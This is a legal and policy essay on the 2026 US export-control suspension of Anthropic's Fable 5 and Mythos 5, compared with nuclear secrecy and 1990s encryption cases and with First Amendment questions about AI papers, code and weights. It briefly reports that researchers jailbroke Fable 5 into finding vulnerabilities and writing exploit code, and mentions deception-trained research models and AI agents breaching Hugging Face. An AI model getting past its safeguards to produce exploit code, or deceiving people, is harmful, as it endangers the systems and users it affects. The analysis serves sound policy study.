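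In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

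Press accounts differ on when access returned, partly because the two models came back separately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates:

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Government approves access for a set of US organisations |
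| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Restored, with wider partner access still under discussion with officials |

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. A letter of 30 June from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three commitments the company had made: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contained no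 criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes lists of controlled items, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without notice-and-comment rulemaking. BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

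Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, the regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor basis for barring a Canadian programmer, and the letter did not specify what military-intelligence use the models served. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits a frontier model much better, but the Commerce Department still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

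Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses the border. The rule plausibly applies if an Anthropic engineer on a work visa can open the file containing Fable 5's weights.

The export rules are much harder to apply to an ordinary customer, who sends a question over the internet and gets an answer while the weights stay on a computer the customer never sees. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in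 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it.

The regulations also exempt published software, which Harvard Law Review describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. This defence seems weaker than the argument about remote access, since Anthropic had published a way to use the model but kept the model itself secret. The exemption is a much better fit for a model whose weights anyone can download, so export law may have the least power over the models that are hardest to recall.

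### The government's case

The government's best legal argument concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities this way, giving the laboratory access is arguably close to handing over the technology. The government could also treat the answers themselves as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, so the government would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers.

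According to Sacks, who gave the government's version, a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. In this account, the letter was a last resort against something close to a cyberweapon. The worry was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and the only difference between it and a product for hundreds of millions of people was its safeguards. An official who believed those safeguards had failed could not have spent months writing a rule. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the episode, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

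However, the public evidence that the safeguards had failed is weak. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. It also says that the Commerce Department's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department has not published an assessment that contradicts this.

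The restriction was also poorly suited to the danger. If a jailbreak had turned Fable 5 into a cyberweapon, American criminals could have used it as easily as foreign ones, but the letter did not apply to Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its American and foreign users apart. Export law restricts access by nationality and location, which makes sense for keeping technology from a rival state but much less sense for preventing misuse by anyone with an account.

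In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026), but he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The letter had not gone through an interagency review, and Kessler said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications but do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off every foreign user with fewer checks than it would normally need to approve a licence for one of them.

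### OpenAI and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day officials allowed Mythos 5 to return to some organisations, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it instead released the model to a small group of partners it had identified to officials. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

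Anthropic faced a licence requirement backed by the threat reported in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, whereas OpenAI received a request it could lawfully have refused. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have drawn a lesson from Anthropic's treatment two weeks earlier. This is an inference, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since leading laboratories were already letting CAISI test models before release. But Kessler's testimony supports the inference. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

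The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of this secrecy has a purpose, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train a model to score well on it. Those risks do not explain why the procedure is also secret, including who decides and how a company can object. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded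 research centres check the assessments and that officials publish criteria for trusted partners. A company that defends hospitals or banks currently cannot find out how to qualify for early access.

The government's later steps were also voluntary. In September, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in writing to monitor their systems' abilities and work with independent evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In October, three federal agencies issued ten recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By early December 2026, no official appears to have said publicly which models, if any, had gone through the August framework, and no second export order against a model appears to have become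 public.

### Publicity, prospectivity, generality and legality

The day after the letter, Frazier judged it by four requirements of the rule of law, most of them from Fuller's list. The letter did worst on publicity. The public learned of the restriction from Anthropic, and could read the letter four days later only because Bloomberg had obtained it. "Is informed" letters are normally private, which makes sense when an announcement would warn a smuggler. Here, users of a popular product noticed the restriction at once, so keeping the letter private hid only the reasons for it.

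The result on prospectivity is more mixed. Lutnick required a licence only from that evening onwards and did not punish Anthropic for having released Fable 5. Frazier objects to the surprise. A few scholars had predicted that officials might use export law this way, but the laboratories had not planned for it, and Anthropic had spent the weeks before the launch testing its safeguards with government help. Developers now know that such a letter may arrive after a release, but still can't tell what would trigger one.

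Generality requires officials to treat like cases alike. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether other developers would receive letters. The government reportedly had no plans to send them any. It could answer that a jailbreak of Fable 5 was more serious because the underlying model was more capable. That would be a good reason, but officials would need to state it as a standard and apply it to the next model with similar abilities. Their silence also encouraged suspicion of a grudge, because the Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

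The letter's legal basis was doubtful but not absurd. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, concluded that the letter's legal backing was novel and uncertain. The House members also asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, but this may not settle the question, because the letter also relied on the Act's emerging-technology section.

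### What the courts decided

Only a court could have resolved the doubts about remote access, and none had the opportunity to rule. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allowed and broke a separate rule that protects "informational materials" from sanctions.

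Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls. American courts do not usually decide disputes that have ended, except when a short-lived government action is likely to recur. Legion could have tried to use that exception, but a small company has little reason to pay for a lawsuit once it has its product back. Legion also faced an unusual obstacle, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary judicial review provisions. A challenger therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

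Courts did rule on the government's other dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted access to the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

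Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found most of this unlawful on 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and violated the procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Days before Hegseth called the company a threat, he had proposed compelling it to supply the military on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

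Lin permanently blocked the designation. The government had appealed Lin's earlier temporary injunction in April (AP, 2026), but no appeal of the August judgment appears to have become public by early December.

Anthropic lost a parallel case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different procurement statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under the ruling, a supplier's limits on how the government uses its product can count as a supply-chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. The majority also rejected free-speech and due-process arguments like those that had succeeded in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed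 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree to rehear it. The designation stays in force until a court or the government changes it.

Both rulings concern whom the government buys from, so neither settles whether the June letter was lawful. They show that a judge can examine officials' real motives when there are records to compare with their stated reasons. But such review takes time. Even Lin's temporary injunction came about a month after Trump's announcement, while the export controls lasted only 18 days.

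### What Congress could change

The main critics all want Congress to act, but they disagree about how much power it should give officials. In a later commentary, the Cato Institute calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and says it is in some ways worse than drug approval by the FDA, which has to give technical reasons and allow appeals. Cato still opposes FDA-style approval for AI. It wants a narrow statute that covers only significant risks and tells companies what officials may do.

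The Center for American Progress would accept a broader power because it thinks a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the restriction. Rozenshtein, in Lawfare, leaves open whether the country should license frontier models, but argues that Congress must set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch them on and off. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair and transparent statutory process.

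Under a narrow statute of the kind Cato favours, officials might have had no power on 12 June to act on a jailbreak that revealed only what weaker models could already do. Under the Center for American Progress's proposal, Lutnick could probably have acted that evening but would have had to disclose the restriction and defend it in court. The narrow statute better protects companies from a president who wants to punish them, while the Center's temporary power is more useful against a danger legislators failed to foresee. However, court review would have to be very fast to matter in a dispute that lasts 18 days.

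The Center for American Progress adds that the safeguards in any of these statutes should apply whichever legal authority the government uses. Otherwise, even if Congress passed a careful licensing law, perhaps one of the bills members introduced that summer, officials could avoid its hearings and deadlines by sending another export letter.

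## What do the nuclear and cryptography cases mean for AI papers, code and weights?

The export letter of June 2026 had a precedent in the 1990s, when American officials used export law to keep a graduate student from publishing a few pages of encryption software. Federal judges had to decide whether software counts as speech. Congress had gone much further with nuclear weapons in 1946, when it made information about them secret no matter who discovered it. An American judge reviewing a ban on an AI paper, or a licence for releasing model weights, would look first to the disputes over these restrictions.

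### Secret from the moment it exists

Physicists started keeping nuclear research secret before any government made them. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues in the United States to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

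Congress made secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act now defines "Restricted Data" as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material that fuels them, or using that material to generate energy. This data is secret unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home from public textbooks has created Restricted Data. Sharing it is a crime if the physicist has reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

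The secrecy rule is a general law that officials can only loosen, by declassifying information whose publication would not create an "undue risk". For reactors, Congress chose licensing instead. The 1946 Act kept them in government hands, but the 1954 Act let companies and universities run them with a licence. For research reactors, section 104(c) directs the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to impose only the minimum regulation needed to protect public safety and national security, and to permit "widespread and diverse research and development". A university still has to apply, accept inspections and guard its fuel, but it can cite the section against a requirement that adds little safety. In 1986 the commission told research reactor operators to stop using highly enriched uranium, which can also fuel a bomb, but only if suitable replacement fuel and federal money were available.

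Section 104(c) directly addresses the worry that officials will refuse too much research because nobody blames them for lost discoveries. It works partly because research reactors are small. The largest one the commission licenses produces less than 1% of the heat of a typical power reactor, so an accident can do much less damage. Small size is a weaker assurance of safety in AI, because better methods can make a small model as capable as an older large one.

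### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Morland maintained that all the information came from unclassified sources.

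The government had to meet a strict test. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government must show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The government must prove every part of that standard, so a harm that only may happen, that depends on many later choices, or that the country could repair should not be enough.

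Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin decided in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that Morland's article met the test. He found that it contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that had not appeared in public, as the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and put them together. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and a team of scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

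Warren's main argument was about the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but people can later repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help cause a nuclear war. He offered the two sides mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, and issued an injunction on 26 March when that failed. He also held that the danger alone would have justified the injunction, even without the Atomic Energy Act.

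The weak point in this reasoning is the word "immediate". A foreign government would have had to read the article, spend years building a bomb and then use it. Warren let the size of the possible disaster make up for the number of steps needed to reach it, and a judge who did the same for AI could stop almost any paper by imagining a bad enough outcome. Experts also disagreed about the danger. Morland recalls in his introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for publication.

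The case ended before any higher court settled the matter. On 16 September 1979, the Press Connection, another Madison newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day because an injunction could no longer keep the information secret. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and The Progressive ran the article as its November cover story. The injunction had delayed publication by about six months.

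### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped limit their spread. Control of materials probably helped more. In 1964, the Livermore laboratory hired young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design an atomic bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory judged workable, but they had no plutonium to build it with. Secrecy had also failed to stop Soviet spies, who helped their country test a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

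Secrecy seems to have gained time, which Warren thought valuable in itself, but it also hindered some peaceful research. Around 1970, the government told KMS, a private company working on laser fusion, that its ideas were Restricted Data. KMS could continue only under a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission, even though it was spending its own money. The criminal penalties have seldom been tested in court. Mark and Scher explain that prosecutors avoid such trials because the evidence can reveal more of the secret, so researchers have few judgments from which to learn the limits.

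### From a warning letter to a presidential directive

Congress never made cryptography born secret. When university researchers began publishing good encryption methods in the 1970s, officials who wanted to stop them had to rely mainly on arms export rules, which treated encryption as a munition.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that its members might break the export rules by presenting cryptography papers at meetings that foreigners attended. He wrote in a private capacity, and a Senate committee later found that the agency had not ordered the letter, but it still frightened people. That October, on the advice of Stanford University's lawyers, Professor Martin Hellman presented two students' papers for them, because the university could more easily defend a professor.

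The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a group that the American Council on Education had convened at the agency's request proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their drafts. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Three years earlier, the government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on his patent application. Many researchers submitted papers, and the agency rarely objected, so review did little to hinder research. But it could protect a secret only if everyone who had the paper cooperated. In 1989, the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and put it on the internet.

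In 1982, the Defense Department caused researchers to withdraw about 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which governs how agencies may control the results of federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. Otherwise, it may not restrict the research or its publication, except as a statute provides.

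NSDD-189 requires officials to consider, before they award a grant, whether the work needs classification, so a university can decline a project that it could never publish. Officials cannot leave the work in an undefined category of "sensitive" research and then object just before a conference. But the directive's exception for statutes allows export controls, it does not cover privately funded research, and a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

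### The licence for Snuffle

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle, an encryption method he had written, along with its source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and he needed an export licence for all three. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing component. Bernstein had written it partly to make a political point about the export rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions, a common mathematical tool. Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption method.

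Bernstein sued in 1995. The State Department then conceded that the paper was free to publish, but still required a licence for the code and the instructions. In 1996, President Clinton moved authority over most civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, Bernstein could publish his code on paper but needed a licence to put the same text on a disk or a website.

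The appeal judges assessed this system using two Supreme Court decisions about licensing speech. Freedman v. Maryland (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and to provide for a prompt court decision. The board also had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected, though judges disagree about whether this requirement applies to every licence. City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988) concerned a mayor who could refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property. The Court held that officials may not have unlimited discretion over who may speak, because they could punish critics without admitting it, and speakers would censor themselves to stay in favour.

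The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) found that the encryption rules failed both tests. Officials decided each case by asking whether the export suited "national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that barely limited their discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a denial in court. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm.

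Before applying these tests, the judges had to decide whether source code is speech. They held, by two votes to one, that it is when cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine, but the majority replied that a little usefulness does not remove the protection of speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, calling source code a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought that most people who download it want to use it and have no interest in its ideas, and that Bernstein should have challenged only the rules' effect on him.

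The Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other judges still cite its reasoning. The larger panel never ruled, because the government changed its rules and let Bernstein post his work.

The best surviving precedent is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will reduce it. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back because the Commerce Department had just relaxed the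 rules.

The January 2000 change let anyone post freely available encryption source code after notifying the government, and let companies sell most ordinary encryption products abroad after a single technical review. It came partly because of Bernstein's victories and partly because software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals who already sold strong encryption.

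### What encryption controls achieved

The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption and let intelligence agencies read some foreign messages for longer, though nobody outside those agencies can measure this benefit. The harms are easier to see. Bernstein first asked for permission in 1992 and waited more than seven years. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, Junger worried that the rules might not allow foreign students to join the class. The Ninth Circuit cited evidence that software companies avoided criticising the licensing system because they depended on its officials.

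The controls also made some people less safe. American companies built deliberately weak encryption into the products they exported, and much of it stayed in use after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on it. Section 104(c) was a more sensible way to regulate research than the encryption rules, because it required officials to weigh the value of research and limited what they could demand.

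### Papers

Four restrictions on AI would raise different questions in an American court:

| Restriction | Does it burden speech? | What the government would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing a private AI paper | Yes | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Licence to post training code | Probably | Narrow standards, quick decisions and prompt court review |
| Licence to release weights | Disputed, and probably not in most cases | Little, unless a court finds that speech is involved |
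| Licence to sell remote access | Indirectly, through what users ask and read | An important interest for security rules, and much more for rules about what answers may say |

A paper is the clearest case. Suppose a university team discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. To stop publication, the government would have to show that the paper itself would surely lead to disaster soon. But someone else would first have to read it, obtain the chips, train a dangerous model and misuse or lose control of it. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for banning publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which gives the government better evidence that such systems can do harm, but it would still have to connect the harm to this paper. A paper that printed working attack code for a flaw in hospital software,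 before anyone could repair it, would come much closer to justifying a ban.

Mark and Scher think classifying some AI research is sound policy and suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Congress would have to pass a new statute, because no existing law lets officials classify private AI research in general. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising powers for overseeing AI. A new statute would also be hard to draft. The Act covers "all data" about atomic weapons, a small field in which few people outside government work, but all data about training capable AI would include much of statistics, chip design and ordinary computer science.

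The government has more control over people who agree to secrecy. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit writings for approval before publishing them. An AI company that takes a classified contract may have to accept similar terms for that work. For research funded by an ordinary federal grant, NSDD-189 still directs officials to either classify the work or leave it unrestricted.

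### Training code

Training code resembles Snuffle because engineers write it in languages such as Python, and colleagues read it to learn how a method works. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models. They expect the protection to be strongest in universities, because Bernstein was an academic and a company's code is also commercial property.

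The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected speech. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the code did. According to Mark and Scher, courts have often upheld software rules on this ground since Bernstein, including rules on files for making guns. A licence requirement for posting AI training code would be more likely to survive in court if Congress named the dangerous functions, set a deadline for decisions and let applicants go to court quickly. A licence that officials could refuse in "the national interest" would repeat the mistake of the encryption rules.

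Running the code is further from speech than posting it. A developer who uses thousands of chips to train a model is operating machinery, whatever ideas went into the program. Mark and Scher say that developing a language model is not an expressive activity, but they recognize that a court might protect it and advise legislators to plan for a high level of protection. Their view that development is not expressive seems more persuasive for a rule triggered by the amount of computing, because such a rule applies whatever ideas the code expresses.

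### Weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the code that a computer runs, and say that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. But the judges expressed no opinion on object code, because Bernstein's case did not involve any, and the lower court had called it protected language. The case therefore lends little support to the comparison, though the comparison may still be right.

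Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the argument more carefully. He compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns almost nothing by reading the weights. An expert can learn a good deal by running the model, but Rozenshtein argues that this does not make the weights speech. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech, because otherwise every object would count as speech about itself.

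Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might release weights to protest regulation, and the government would then need an important reason, unrelated to silencing the protest, to restrict the release. A restriction might also prevent people from using a model at all, much as a ban on a video game's software would keep people from playing it. He considers this a minor problem for weights because most people use models over the internet and don't need a copy.

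The padlock argument causes the most difficulty for safety researchers. The Ninth Circuit valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the method. A team that trains a small model to deceive people, then publishes its weights so that others can check the result, is doing something similar. In 2000, the lawyer Lee Tien argued that the First Amendment should presumptively cover software whenever someone publishes it to communicate. The law professor Robert Post disagreed in *Encryption Source Code* (2000), arguing that coverage depends on the social setting, so the same file could be protected in a scientific exchange and unprotected as a product. Post's approach would suit the deceptive model well, but it is hard to apply in advance because anybody can use the weights for either purpose once they are online.

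EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, disagrees with Rozenshtein. In a 2026 article on the controls on Anthropic's models, it argues that code is still speech and that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and evenhanded. EFF is persuasive about arbitrary power, but it extends the protection of source code to models too quickly, given that nobody can read a model the way people read source code. Rozenshtein has the better view of ordinary weight releases, but courts should leave room to protect researchers who publish weights as evidence.

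American judges have rarely had to decide the question, because the export rules generally exempt published software. Harvard Law Review connects that exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the Commerce Department also exempted published weights from a category for model weights that it created in January 2025 and abandoned that May. The voluntary federal review of 2026 apparently leaves out open-weight models too, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If Congress required a licence to publish weights, the courts would probably have to rule.

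Courts could uphold limits on publishing weights even if weights were speech. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, even though the training was speech and the government had not proved that an attack was near. Mark and Scher compare this to releasing a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. The comparison is useful, but the 2010 case concerned people who worked directly with known terrorist groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

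### Paid remote access

A customer who pays for remote access never receives the weights, so the free-speech question is about what the customer types and what the model answers. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as speech at that early stage of the case. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says that the ruling went against both law and logic. The law professor Peter Salib argued in 2024 that AI outputs are not protected speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce, because the model amplifies that person's speech, but they doubt that a model has speech rights of its own.

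In their view, a licence for remote access could burden speech in the same way as a cinema licence. How strict a court would be depends on what the licence requires. A rule that developers must prevent theft of their weights doesn't restrict what anyone says, and courts would probably uphold it if it served an important purpose. A rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon is based on content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. It could probably meet that test for weapons. A condition against "harmful" political opinions would almost certainly fail.

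The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a content-neutral permit system, such as one for large events in a park, does not need all of Freedman's procedural safeguards. A licence based partly on what a model may say might not qualify for that exception. S. 2938, the testing bill in Congress, sets no deadline for its tests, so a court that treated a model's release as speech might object to it for the same reason the Ninth Circuit objected to referral to the president with no time limit. The June 2026 export letter would be more vulnerable, since it came with no published standard, deadline or appeal. Congress could avoid much of this risk by specifying the tests a model must pass and requiring a decision within, for example, 60 days.

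### Where AI differs

Weights are more dangerous to publish than the nuclear information in Morland's article. A country with the article still needed reactors, factories and scientists, and Warren counted on those obstacles even as he stopped publication. Someone who downloads a capable model needs only enough computers to run it. The nuclear experience therefore supports stricter control of weights than of papers. It also suggests controlling advanced chips, the scarce ingredient for AI. Mark and Scher warn that the barrier to getting chips is lower than the one around nuclear material, and it will fall further as training becomes cheaper.

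The cryptography case supports openness more than the nuclear case does, but for a reason that applies only partly to AI. Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so spreading it made most people safer even though it also helped some criminals and spies. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Which side gains more may depend on whether defenders get it first. Restricting access for a period before wider release could help defenders get the model first, while a permanent ban on publication would deny them its benefits.

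The First Amendment also protects researchers who want to publish, but they are often not the ones doing the most dangerous work. Leading AI companies already keep their weights and many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A university group or an open-weight developer could use Bernstein's arguments to challenge a rule requiring a licence to publish. A company that secretly trains a far more capable model and uses it only internally has published nothing, so those arguments would do little to protect it from a rule on training or internal use.

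## How has biology decided who may do dangerous experiments?

Since the 1970s, American biologists have needed approval before beginning some experiments. The approval has come from their own universities, federal officials, a city government and, for research on people, ethics boards. Most of these bodies get their power from the federal money that laboratories accept. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research themselves, so much of this system would not apply to them.

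### Asilomar, NIH and Cambridge

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Berg's group worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private.

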